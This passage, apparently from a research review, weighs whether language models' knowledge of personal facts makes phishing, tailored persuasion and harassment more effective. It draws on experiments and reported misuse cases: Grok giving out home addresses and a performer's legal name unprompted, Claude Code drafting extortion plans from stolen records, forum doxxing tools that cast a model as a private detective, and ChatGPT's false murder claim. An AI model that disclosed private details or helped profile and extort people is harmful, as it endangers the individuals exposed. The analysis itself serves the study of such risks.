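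That gain seems to have come from mentioning the coworker. At the highest level, 300 of the 358 emails had a named sender who mentioned the coworker, and participants said they would open the link in 47.3% of them. The published figures imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58, which is lower than for emails based on the workplace alone. GPT-4o selected which emails would mention the coworker, so other differences between the emails could have contributed. Still, one fact about a relationship may make an email more effective than several facts about the job, and the staff page that lists Hanna probably also gives a colleague's first name.

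Recipients may also be less likely to warn others about more detailed emails. Among participants who would not have opened the link, the share who would have reported the email fell from 37% at the lowest level to 28% at the highest.

Older work also found that phishing is more effective when the sender has information about the target. Francia and colleagues cite *SpearSim*, a study in which people who knew more about their targets wrote phishing messages that deceived more recipients. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which information from social networks raised the success rate from 16% to 72%.

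Their own study suggests why the benefit might level off. They had several models write phishing emails based on 3,268 posts from 200 public Instagram accounts, but did not send the emails to the account holders. By one statistical measure of information, each new post added very little after about the fifth. New names of people, places and organisations kept appearing, about one every two posts, but the emails rarely used them. A typical email contained only one or two details about the target, and the model invented most of the rest.

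If an email has room for only one or two personal details, an attacker needs only a few facts about the recipient. People with short profiles were among the most likely to click on Czybik and colleagues' emails, and Hanna resembles them more than she does the other two groups. Her staff page alone could provide enough details for such an email. Ten more facts memorized by a model would add little, unless one of them was much more useful than anything on the page.

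### Right and wrong details

Wrong personal details can also hurt an attack. For *Artificial Scams*, a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, Maroni (2026) built a system of agents that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Starting with only an email address, the system guesses the owner's name, looks for social media accounts, picks a topic that might interest the person and writes an email.

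Eight of the 28 students who received a personalised email clicked (29%), compared with 1 of the 27 who received a generic one (4%). Chance alone would rarely produce such a large gap, but Maroni did not assign the students to the two groups at random. Those in the personalised group came from courses related to cybersecurity and machine learning. They had filled in a consent form, so they knew that an email might come, which could have made them more careful or more curious. The university's IT department supplied the addresses for the generic group, whose emails went out about three weeks later.

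Maroni then looked at which personalised emails had worked.

| Personalised email | Recipients | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Correct name | 23 | 8 (35%) |
| Wrong name | 5 | 0 |
| Relevant topic | 14 | 7 (50%) |
| Irrelevant or generic topic | 14 | 1 (7%) |

Maroni concludes that getting the name right is essential. This is plausible, and one of the five people whose names were wrong wrote back to point out the apparent mix-up. But five people are too few to establish it. All eight clicks came from the 23 people whose names were right, and there would be a 16% chance of that even if the name made no difference.

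The result for the topic is stronger, since a gap that large would arise by chance only about 3% of the time. However, the system could find a relevant topic only for people whose interests were visible online, and they may click more or less readily than others.

The agents had made many more mistakes in earlier tests on people with personal websites. They found the right name for only about half of 152 email addresses, and more than a quarter of their attempts to find an Instagram account turned up the wrong one. The topics they chose suited the accounts they had found in 85.5% of cases but suited the real person in only 50.5%, so at least a third of the topics suited somebody else instead. Heiding and colleagues' agent, which also knew each person's affiliation and field, described the wrong person only 4% of the time.

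These errors matter for an attacker who relies on a model's memory. Suppose a correct detail raises the chance of a click by G, a wrong one lowers it by L, and the detail is correct with probability c. Including it helps only if:

c × G > (1 − c) × L

If a correct personal detail helps a phishing message as much as a wrong one hurts it, including the detail helps on average only when it is right more than half the time. When Staufer and Morehouse tested GPT-4o's memory, it gave the correct occupation for 2 of 30 ordinary people. At that rate, a correct occupation would have to help more than 14 times as much as a wrong one hurts. Heiding and colleagues' web profiles were accurate 88% of the time, so using them would help on average unless a wrong profile hurt more than seven times as much as a correct one helped.

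In Staufer and Morehouse's tests, GPT-4o's apparent confidence was a poor guide to whether a detail was correct, so an attacker who included only the high-confidence details could still get some wrong.

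## Experiments that give a model personal data and ask it to persuade

Tailored persuasion requires more of its target than phishing does, because the target has to change an opinion or a decision rather than open a link. In most experiments on it, researchers give the model correct facts about each participant, so the results don't depend on what the model remembers. The results still give a rough upper limit on how much a model's memory could add to persuasion, since a model is unlikely to use facts it remembers better than the same facts in its prompt. That limit looks low for political opinions and uncertain for behaviour, and it is unknown for intimate facts such as debts or illness.

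### Debates against GPT-4

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate social and political questions online, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant defended an assigned side for ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant. In half the debates, the opponent could see the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers prompted GPT-4 to use these facts to make its arguments more convincing.

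Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The main result is the change in the odds that a participant ends up agreeing more with the opponent, compared with debating a human who had no personal data. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.)

| Opponent | Change in odds | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
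| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than the human debaters 64.4% of the time, leaving out ties, which corresponds to an 81.2% increase in odds.

1.812 ÷ (1 + 1.812) = 64.4%

Neither figure is the effect of the personal data, because the comparison changes both who is arguing and what the opponent knows. The last two rows of the table isolate the data:

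1.812 ÷ 1.219 ≈ 1.487

Having the data raised GPT-4's odds by 48.7%, but the confidence interval runs from −2.9% to +127.6%. The paper originally reported this difference as statistically significant because of a calculation error. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) corrected the error in *Author Correction*, and the difference is no longer significant (P = 0.07). They now advise caution in attributing GPT-4's advantage to personalisation rather than to its general ability to persuade.

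The interval is wide because only 150 people debated each version of GPT-4. An experiment of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if personal data raise the odds by about 84%. The result is compatible with both a large benefit from the data and no benefit.

Other results in the paper don't settle the matter. Human debaters given the same facts were not measurably more persuasive. GPT-4 wrote in much the same style with and without the data, so any benefit probably came from its choice of arguments. GPT-4 with personal data was the only opponent that tended to move participants towards its side. In the other debates, participants tended to move further towards the side they had been told to defend.

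### Larger trials on political opinion

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments large enough to measure small effects. In total, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 models, which tried to change their minds on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group had no persuasive conversation.

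The researchers personalised the conversations in three ways. The simplest was to include the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it in the prompt. The second was to train models on earlier conversations together with each participant's opinions and nine demographic and political facts, such as age and party. In the third, a separate model used all of this information to predict which of several replies would persuade the participant most, and the chatbot sent that one.

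Conversations without personalisation moved opinions by 8.5 points. Personalising them added 0.43 points across the three methods (interval 0.22 to 0.64), so the personal data made the models about 5% more persuasive. No method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

Other changes to the models had much larger effects. A prompt telling the model to present facts and evidence shifted political opinions 2.29 points more (interval 1.84 to 2.75) than a prompt that only told it to be as persuasive as possible. This gain was about five times the gain from giving the model the participant's personal details. Picking the reply that a separate model rated most persuasive added 2.32 points for models with downloadable weights. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that the methods that made models more persuasive made their claims less accurate.

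If a model remembered these details for one person in ten and wrote generic messages to everyone else, the average gain would be about 0.04 points. A model probably remembers them for a smaller share of people like Hanna Brandt.

Smaller experiments had already produced similar results. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues asked GPT-4 to change people's views on immigration (1,862 participants) and on teachers' political views in the classroom (1,819). GPT-4 sent some participants one generic message and others one message based on their traits and beliefs. Two further groups had six-turn conversations with it, each group in a different style. The researchers had expected the generic message to do worst, but all four approaches moved opinions by about 2.5 to 4 points, and the tailored message was not clearly better than the generic one.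 The experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least 2 points, so they would have missed a gain of 0.43 points.

A year earlier, Hackenburg and Margetts had found no benefit from fitting political messages to people's demographics. Teeny and Matz warned against concluding that AI cannot make personalised persuasion work, and Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed in *Reply to Teeny and Matz*. They had tested one model with one kind of prompt, and described their result as a possible lower bound on what models can do.

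These results are more consistent than their headlines suggest. The GPT-4 debates and the experiments that found no effect were all too small to rule out a gain of about 5%. The large trial measured a gain of that size with a narrow interval, so its result is the best estimate for political conversations based on this kind of data.

That estimate is an average, which can hide large effects on a few people. If personalisation moved 5% of participants by 8.6 points and had no effect on the rest, the average gain would still be 0.43 points. The average matters to someone trying to sway an election, but someone who wants to exploit particular people would look for the 5%. These trials don't show whether such a group exists.

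### Why demographic facts help so little

Personalisation can help only if different people respond to different arguments and the available facts reveal who will respond to which. Suppose there are two arguments. Each moves half of the population by 10 points and the other half by 6, but the halves are reversed. Sending everyone the same argument moves opinions by 8 points on average. If q is the chance of sending a person the better argument, and D is the difference between the two effects (here 4 points), then:

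gain over a generic message = (2q − 1) × D ÷ 2

Knowing exactly which argument works better on each person would add 2 points. If the facts lead to the better argument only 60% of the time, the gain falls to 0.4 points. Below 50%, the tailored message does worse than a generic one.

Demographic facts may be a weak guide to what will persuade someone. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, the 2024 experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts, cites a test in which none of nine models accurately reproduced the range of political opinions in 22 US demographic groups. A model that knows someone is a 50-year-old woman with a degree may still misjudge which argument would persuade her.

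According to Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) in *Personalized to Persuade*, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring to a trait should not help if the person doesn't consider that trait important. Teeny and Matz recommend using richer psychological information, such as personality or moral values.

So far, personality data have produced modest and uneven gains. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated political adverts as slightly more persuasive when the adverts matched their personality. In another experiment, tailoring product adverts to people's openness to new experiences improved their attitudes and intention to buy, but tailoring to neuroticism did not help. According to the survey, a strong generic message often persuades nearly as well as a personalised one.

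An obvious reference to someone's background can make a model less persuasive. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang asked 407 people to consider a decision about a city's flood barriers, which was invented so that nobody would have a prior opinion. Participants read the experts' budget recommendation and then talked to an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued against it. One version used analogies from the participant's job or hobbies and told the participant it was doing so. A neutral, untailored version was the most persuasive. Adding a warm tone to the tailored version made up for its loss of persuasiveness but did not make it more persuasive than the neutral version.

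In every group, most people who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant. Tailoring made no detectable difference to these decisions, and the arguments were persuasive without it. Explaining flood barriers to Hanna in terms of bookkeeping would show that the assistant has information about her job, but wouldn't give her another reason to oppose the budget.

Personal details may matter more in phishing than in political persuasion because the target of a phishing email has to decide whether the sender is genuine. A colleague's name in an email about an unpaid invoice is evidence that the sender is genuine, but the same name in a message about immigration policy gives the reader no evidence about the policy.

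### Donation appeals and false personalisation

Changing what people do with money is a harder test of persuasion than changing a rating. Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, showed people short social media posts asking for donations to six cancer charities. Participants could split a ten-cent bonus between themselves and the charities. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest.

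Each participant saw generic posts, personalised posts and falsely personalised posts. The personalised posts were written for people of the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity. For the falsely personalised posts, the researchers reversed that profile, so an older, religious, right-leaning man saw a post written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more money than generic ones. Falsely personalised posts raised less than accurately personalised ones, but did not differ significantly from generic ones. In the second experiment, with 642 people, accurately personalised posts raised more than both generic and falsely personalised ones.

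Caffier and colleagues think personalisation worked better in the second experiment because ordinary people had written posts for others with their own profile, whereas the academically trained writers in the first experiment had to write for many groups. This cannot explain the results for the model's posts, because both experiments used the same ones. In the second experiment, the benefit of personalisation did not differ significantly between the model's posts and the human ones, so the change between experiments may be due to chance.

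The amounts were also tiny. A personalised post received 13.7% of the ten-cent bonus and a generic one 11.1%, a difference of about a quarter of a cent. All six posts appeared on one page and drew on the same money, so some of the extra may have come from the other charities rather than from the participants' own share.

The experiment is still useful because it measures both the gain from accurate personalisation (G) and the loss from false personalisation (L). As with phishing emails, personalising helps only if the facts are right often enough, which here means more than L ÷ (G + L) of the time. The table shows this threshold, calculated from the averages in the second experiment. The engagement and persuasiveness rows cover only the posts that GPT-4.5 wrote.

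| Outcome | Personalised | Generic | Falsely personalised | Accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the bonus received (all posts) | 13.7% | 11.1% | 11.0% | 4% |
| Engagement, from −1 (dislike) to 1 (like) | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 86% |
| Persuasiveness, rated from 1 to 7 | 4.93 | 4.94 | 4.55 | no accuracy is enough |

Tailoring a post to the wrong profile clearly lowered its ratings, while tailoring it to the right one barely raised them. In the first experiment, a mismatched profile also lowered both ratings of GPT-4.5's posts. People rated the human posts about equally persuasive whether or not the profile matched, perhaps because the human writers tailored their posts less than GPT-4.5 did.

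For donations, the required accuracy is very uncertain. The 4% estimate depends on a difference of only 0.1 percentage points between the generic and false posts, and the estimates from the first experiment imply around 70%. Caffier and colleagues conclude that inaccurate personalisation backfires and advise fundraisers with unreliable data to use generic messages, advice that the ratings support better than the donation data do.

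GPT-4o was far less than 86% accurate when answering questions about ordinary people's jobs, birthdays and relatives, so posts based on its memory would probably get fewer likes than generic ones.

The penalty could be larger than in the donation experiment. A post written for the wrong age group just seems aimed at someone else, but a message congratulating Hanna on her nursing career shows that the sender doesn't know her. The penalty could also be smaller, because the researchers reversed every trait in the profile at once, whereas a model might get only one detail wrong.

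A careful persuader could avoid the penalty by checking remembered facts on the web, but the search would supply those facts even without the memory. Some of the information in these trials, such as gender, requires neither memory nor search, because a model can usually infer it from the person's name.

### Live advertisements

People in an experiment know researchers are watching them. El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues (2026), in *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?*, placed adverts for a Guardian travel article on Meta's platforms, where users were scrolling as usual. The researchers ran separate tests in the UK for women, men, people aged 18–24 and people aged 55 or over.

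Each group saw five versions of the advert: the image alone, the image with a generic text, and the image with each of three texts that models had tailored to the group. One tailored text adapted the language, one added a theme thought to suit the audience, and one emphasised suitable parts of the article. The table shows the share of users who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each advert.

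| Audience | Image only | Generic text | Adapted language | Added theme | Selected content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55+ | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

The researchers found no significant overall benefit from any of the three approaches, and adapted language significantly reduced engagement among older adults. Compared only with the generic text, adapted language looks better for women and young adults. But the image without any text did about as well as adapted language with these two groups, so the generic text may simply have been a poor advert for them.

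The test also had only one advert of each kind per audience, so a single awkward phrase could explain a difference. It was not a true randomised experiment either, because Meta's tool divides the audience between the adverts, but its algorithm then chooses which people in each group see them. The results therefore describe how such adverts perform on the platform, not how they affect a given reader.

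El Fraihi and colleagues also asked 800 people which text they preferred. Men, women and young adults most often chose the generic text, although it did no better than the others on the platform. Older adults thought people like them would prefer the adapted language, but that version did badly with their age group. People's opinions of a personalised message are therefore a poor guide to how they react to it.

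The wording did affect who saw an advert. When the researchers left the audience open, 62.7% of those who saw the image without text were men, but this fell to 54.4% when they added language adapted for women. Language adapted for older adults cut their share from 14% to 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. Tailored text can influence who gets a message even if it doesn't make the message more persuasive. This is irrelevant to someone who already has Hanna's email address, because they can write to her directly.

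### Five days of personal advice

A chatbot that gives advice every day has more time to use personal data than an advert or donation post, which gets a few seconds of attention, and it might gain influence by becoming a trusted companion. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, tested this with 992 people who discussed their relationships with a chatbot for 15–20 minutes a day over five days.

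The researchers gave the chatbot richer information than the political trials did. One group's chatbot had a profile of each participant, based on a survey of about 26 minutes on life events, lifestyle, hobbies and psychological traits. Another group's chatbot had summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. The control group's chatbot had no information about the participants and started afresh each day.

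Participants noticed the personalisation, but it did not make them feel closer to the chatbot. Closeness grew at about the same rate in all three groups over the five days. To measure overreliance, the researchers had the chatbot suggest new uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and told participants that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. Participants with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group.

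After the first session, the personalised groups were about 0.4 standard deviations less willing to take the chatbot's advice than the control group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resent a chatbot that seems to know them too soon. However, the group whose chatbot used earlier conversations showed the same reluctance, even though there were no earlier conversations to use on the first day. The researchers acknowledge that the chatbot's instructions to personalise its replies could have caused the reluctance. The gap narrowed in later sessions, most clearly for the group with survey profiles.

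Memory of earlier conversations may have encouraged people to reveal more. The number of personal disclosures rose faster in the memory group than in the control group, although the difference in overall averages (3.3 against 3.0) fell just short of statistical significance. Participants' own ratings of how much they had disclosed did not differ between the groups.

The chatbot was trying to help these people, so the study doesn't show what the same information could do for someone trying to exploit them. Five days is also a short time to build trust. In an earlier experiment by Kirk and colleagues, which Akbulut and colleagues cite, access to past chats made people more likely to see a chatbot as a friend than as a tool, but it had no effect on their social or emotional health.

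### What the comparison is with

Many apparent successes of personalisation come from comparisons that change more than the personal data. In the GPT-4 debates, personalised GPT-4's clear advantage was over human opponents. Caffier and colleagues mention an experiment in which personalised conversations with a chatbot increased charitable donations, but the comparison was with unpersonalised conversations about an unrelated topic, so any good conversation about giving might have had the same effect.

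Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang describe a similar problem in four political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, all the participants talked to a chatbot that had been given their political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the chatbot's most effective strategy. The fourth experiment added a group that received unpersonalised answers, and the personalised answers were not significantly more persuasive. A chatbot may use personal details most in conversations that are already going well, which would make the details look effective when they aren't.

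Simulated audiences are also an unreliable substitute for real people. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* reports that models simulating users predicted that personalised chatbots would greatly increase environmentally friendly behaviour. When researchers tested the chatbots on real people, the personalised ones did not differ significantly from unpersonalised ones in their effect on behaviour.

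Pooling the published results would not yet solve these problems. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found only one study that explicitly used personalisation, too few for a combined estimate. It also notes that existing studies almost exclusively measure outcomes, such as changes in attitude or intention, rather than the psychological processes behind them.

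### Debts, illness and grief

People have always feared manipulation tailored to more than their age and party. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024) describes how Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, promoted its supposed success at swaying voters by exploiting their psychological vulnerabilities. None of the experiments described here gave a model information about someone's debts, illness or grief and asked it to exploit them. Such experiments would be hard to justify because they could seriously harm real people.

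Demographic facts are a poor substitute for private details such as a recent death in the family or an unpaid loan, because they place a person in a group of millions whose members want different things. The private details can indicate what one person needs this month, and so which offer might tempt them and when. Suppose Hanna has fallen behind on her rent. A lender with a dishonest contract would not need a better argument than usual if he could reach her in the week the rent was due.

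The small gains in political trials therefore provide little evidence for or against the risk of this kind of manipulation. Intimate facts could be far more useful than demographics, but they could also alarm people who had not shared them, as details about a person's job sometimes seem to do.

One experiment gave the model more intimate data, about people's bodies rather than their circumstances. In *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026), 24 people talked to GPT-4 Turbo through a virtual-reality headset while it argued against their opinions. In some conversations, the headset secretly passed the person's heart rate and pupil size to the model. Participants rated these conversations 1.42 points more persuasive on a seven-point scale (interval 0.66 to 2.17).

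Participants also moved towards the chatbot's position more often in conversations with sensing (25 of 47) than in those without it (12 of 46). These counts include conversations held after the researchers had revealed the sensing.

These effects are large, but the sample is tiny and the data were not the only difference. With sensing on, the prompt also included instructions to infer the person's state and adapt the model's tone. The model's replies contained fewer questions and the conversations were shorter, so a more assertive style might have worked just as well without the data. A fairer test would give the model the same instructions but another person's heart rate.

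A model could not have learned any of this in training. Heart rate changes from minute to minute, and a debt or bereavement may be more recent than the training data. Even for lasting medical conditions, the few tests in the audit of ordinary people found no sign that GPT-4o had learned them.

Companies that run chatbots can get intimate facts much more easily, because users type them in. Fortune (2025) reported that from December 2025 Meta would use people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their adverts, and that they could opt out only by not using the assistant. Someone who asks a chatbot how to cope with debt gives its operator a current and probably accurate fact that may appear nowhere on the web. Removing personal data from the model's weights would not affect how the operator uses these conversations.

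## Reported cases of scams, harassment and exposure

Journalists, prosecutors and AI companies have described many cases since 2024 in which people used models to find, threaten or deceive others. Several involve doxxing (publishing someone's private details to expose them). In most cases, the personal facts came from the web or from stolen records. A model's memory is a plausible source in only two of the cases below, and nobody has confirmed it in either.

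| Case | Source of the personal facts |
|---|---|
| Grok gives out home addresses, 2025 | Web search, almost certainly |
| Students identify strangers with smart glasses, 2024 | Face search and people-search websites |
| Forum users build doxxing tools, 2025–2026 | Leaked databases and search |
| Criminals use Claude to extort and profile victims, 2025–2026 | Stolen records |
| A man stalks 11 women in the United States, 2025 | His own contact with them |
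| Grok reveals a performer's legal name, 2026 | Unknown (memory or search) |
| ChatGPT calls a Norwegian man a murderer, 2024 | The murders were invented; the source of the true family details is unknown |

### Addresses of ordinary people

In December 2025, the technology news site Futurism tested whether Grok, xAI's chatbot, would give out private individuals' home addresses. *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* (Dupré) reports the results for 33 people who were not public figures. The prompts were as simple as a name followed by the word "address".

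Grok gave the correct current home address for 10 people, a former address for 7 and a correct work address for 4. In about a dozen cases it returned someone else's details, often in a list of people with similar names. It refused only once. It frequently added phone numbers, email addresses and relatives' addresses without being asked. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

With only 33 names, the true success rate for current addresses could plausibly be from 17% to 47%. Dupré does not say how Futurism chose the names, and people with unusual names would be easier to find.

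Grok almost certainly found these addresses by searching. In a follow-up article, Dupré writes that Grok gathered the details from databases and other sources across the web. People-search websites publish such profiles, typically with lists of past addresses and relatives. They compile them from public records and from data brokers, which are companies that collect and sell personal data. *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman's (2026) analysis for the US privacy organisation EPIC, also links Grok's answers to data brokers. The 30% success rate is also far higher than Luo and colleagues found when they tested models' memory for phone numbers, although their models were much smaller than Grok.

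Futurism did not repeat the test with search switched off, so a few of the addresses could have come from the model's training data instead of from search. The seven former addresses don't show which source was used, because a database can be as out of date as a model.

Anyone could have looked in the same databases. Dupré points out that they are crowded and hard to read, and that Grok seemed to check their contents against social media profiles, workplace websites and school records. This saved the user some tedious work and did not require the model to have memorized anything about the target.

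Two Harvard students had shown the same division of labour a year earlier, starting from a face instead of a name. *I-XRAY* (Nguyen and Ardayfio, 2024) describes how they photographed a stranger with Meta's smart glasses and ran the picture through PimEyes, a face search engine, to find web pages with matching photographs. A language model read the pages and picked out the person's name and occupation. FastPeopleSearch, a people-search website, then supplied the home address, phone number and relatives' names. WBUR (2025), a Boston radio station, reports that one of the students greeted a man boarding a train at Harvard Square as if they knew each other and mentioned his work. A month later, the man learned from a viral video how the student knew about him.

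The students say the language model made the process fully automatic, but the personal facts came from the other tools. According to LISNews' *Meta smart glasses can be used to dox anyone in seconds*, the system failed on a technology reporter who had opted out of PimEyes. A model might well contain information about a reporter, but it could not use that information without a name.

### Harassment without persuasion

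Unlike a phishing scammer, a harasser with the correct address can do serious harm without convincing the target of anything. The harasser can show up at the target's home or publish the address so that others can join the harassment. Some harassers make hoax calls that send armed police to the victim's home.

Users of Soyjak Party, an anonymous forum with a far-right following, have built tools for finding people's personal details. Antipov (2026), in *Доксинг по кнопке и без опыта* ("Push-button doxxing, no experience needed"), summarises an investigation by the research group Open Measures, which found discussions of at least three tools that had appeared since October 2025. Their makers connected existing language models to leaked databases and search services. A user enters a name and gets back email addresses, accounts, locations and other identifying details. One tool, which appeared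 in March 2026, uses a prompt that tells the model to act as a private detective, and its maker claimed it could produce a complete file from a single request.

Open Measures found finished files on at least four private individuals, as well as mentions of the tools on Kiwi Farms, another forum, and on a Discord channel. Antipov does not report what happened to the four people, but the files show that would-be harassers already use models to research private individuals. The tools' makers could have used any method to find facts about particular people, and they chose leaks and search over what the model remembered.

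Accuracy matters less to a harasser than to a fraudster, whose target may not click a phishing link if one detail is wrong. A stalker who gets a wrong address loses an hour and frightens a stranger, but can then try the next address on the list. An unreliable source, such as a model's memory, can therefore help a stalker even when it is too inaccurate for phishing.

In the United States, a model's memory can add little to what people-search websites already provide. Futurism's test and the students' demonstration both relied on the fact that these sites can legally publish Americans' addresses. Where such sites are rarer, search would find fewer home addresses, but a model would also have had fewer pages to learn them from.

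The case that best fits a model recalling personal details from memory involves an adult film performer in the United States. In early 2026, someone posted a clip of her on X, the social network where the chatbot Grok answers users' questions in public. Another user asked Grok who she was. Reporters at 404 Media, a technology news site, explain in a podcast that this would normally be a request for her stage name. Grok gave her stage name, then added her date of birth and legal name.

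She is a public figure under her stage name, with about 433,000 followers on X, but she had kept her legal name private for more than a decade. People quickly set up fake accounts in her name and posted her legal name on sites that host stolen videos. Others asked Grok where she lived and what car she drove.

The reporters could not establish where Grok got the name. She had paid for services that remove personal details from data brokers' sites, so Grok might have learned the name in training from a page that later disappeared, or found it through search on a page the services had missed. Testing Grok with search switched off could have helped show which explanation was right. Later answers would be less informative because other users had since posted the name and search could find it.

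This case also shows that defining amplification as the difference between two attackers is incomplete, because the definition assumes that someone is already looking for the fact. The user may only have wanted to find more of the performer's videos, and the harassers appeared after Grok had published her name. An unrequested disclosure can create attackers, and the definition does not count that harm, whether the fact came from memory or from search.

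Other harassers do not need AI to supply information about their targets. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) describes a Pennsylvania man who relied on a chatbot's advice while trying to meet women at gyms. He then threatened them, went to their homes and workplaces, and published their names and locations. The indictment covers 11 women. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1506* (2026), the charging documents reportedly described ChatGPT as his "therapist" and "best friend", and he pleaded guilty in March 2026. He had met the women himself, so the chatbot's alleged role was to encourage him.

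Court Watch, a site that follows court filings, reports that an affidavit in another cyberstalking case accuses a man of using Grok to make sexual images of his victim. Removing every fact about the victim from the model would not have prevented this.

### Criminals with stolen records

Companies that run AI models can see some misuse that journalists cannot. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks and steal data. The attacks may have affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including healthcare providers and religious institutions. Claude analysed the stolen financial records to set ransom demands of $75,000 to $500,000, and wrote ransom notes that quoted the victims' figures.

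The organisations were the main targets, but their records contained private individuals' data. Claude also drew up "profit plans", whose options included extorting those individuals directly. One example plan that Anthropic reconstructed for illustration in the report includes threatening an organisation's major donors with disclosure of their donations. Anthropic does not say that the criminal carried out this part of the plan.

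Another criminal in the same report used data that malware had copied from people's browsers. According to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, Claude turned their browsing histories into profiles with ranked lists of their interests and patterns in their behaviour. A browsing history can reveal an illness or a debt, so this case comes closer to the use of intimate facts than any of the persuasion experiments. ASIS International describes how the criminal built the profiles and prioritised victims, but does not say whether anyone used the profiles to manipulate a particular person.

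The AI Incident Database also lists a Telegram bot that supported romance scams and advertised Claude as a "high EQ model" (one with high emotional intelligence). Victims of such scams usually reveal their own circumstances as the conversation goes on.

More recent cases follow the same pattern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. One French-speaking criminal ran a shop for stolen payment cards that gave buyers the cardholders' personal details and a map of their addresses. He also combined several leaked French datasets into a searchable service, including one with about 400,000 customer records from a telecoms company. A Russian espionage group used AI to collect information from public sources and build target lists for phishing. Its targets were mainly officials and defence companies rather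 than private individuals.

A surveillance tool that OpenAI discovered also relied on outside data. Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool* reports that it was built to collect anti-Chinese posts from social media in real time. The tool ran on Meta's open Llama model, and OpenAI noticed it because the developers had used OpenAI's tools to fix their code.

Stolen records are more useful to a criminal than a model's memory in almost every way. They are more recent and more exact, and contain facts that were never on the web. Someone who stole the veterinary practice's accounts would learn which suppliers Hanna pays, how much and when. He could then write to her about a real invoice, even if her name had been removed from a model's weights.

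### False statements about real people

In August 2024, a Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. All of this was false, but *AI hallucinations* (2025), by the European privacy group noyb, says the answer was right about his home town and the number and sex of his children. The group filed a complaint on his behalf with Norway's data protection authority.

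The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* says it is unclear how the true details got into ChatGPT's answer. They could have come from the model's weights, although Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that Holmen has no public profile in Norway. He had also entered a string of other prompts that might have contained clues about his family.

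A third possible explanation is chance. A model that invents three children and picks each one's sex at random will make them all boys one time in eight. It is much less likely to get the town right as well. But a great many people ask chatbots about themselves, and only the most disturbing answers reach a privacy group, so a case like this could still be a coincidence.

A false accusation is dangerous because people may believe it, so a convincing correction can undo some of the harm. Corrections can't repair the damage from disclosing someone's address, because the address is already correct. In this case, the true details made the harm worse by tying the false story to this particular man and making it more believable. He told noyb he was most scared that someone could read the answer and believe it.

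Search also affects the two harms differently. It makes disclosure easier, but noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped calling the man a murderer once it began to look people up on the web. Deleting true facts about him from the model's weights could not have removed the false claim, because the murders were never in any record. People with little web presence are most at risk of this kind of error, because models tend to invent more about them.

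Search does not always prevent AI models from making false statements. Indicator, a publication about online deception, mentions a man who allegedly took more than $1.3 million from several women while posing as an American football player. When people doubted him, he pointed to an AI-written summary in Google's search results that contained false information about him and supported his story.

Some errors combine both harms. If Grok gives a stalker the address of someone with a similar name, the address is wrong for the target but reveals where another person lives. Soyjak Party users warned each other that the models behind their tools could mix up different people or invent details. Antipov observes that a false file can start a harassment campaign against someone uninvolved.

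### How cases come to light

These reports show that such things happen, but reveal little about how often. Futurism and the Harvard students demonstrated what a stalker could do, without evidence that one had done it. The press prefers shocking stories, so it rarely covers cases where a chatbot refuses to find an address. Noyb is also a party to the dispute it describes.

AI companies choose which cases to publish and have reasons to present themselves as vigilant. Anthropic says that its 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it selected the most notable and novel ones. This selection favours cases of skilled hacking over cases such as a man asking a chatbot about his former wife. The company can also report only the misuse it detects.

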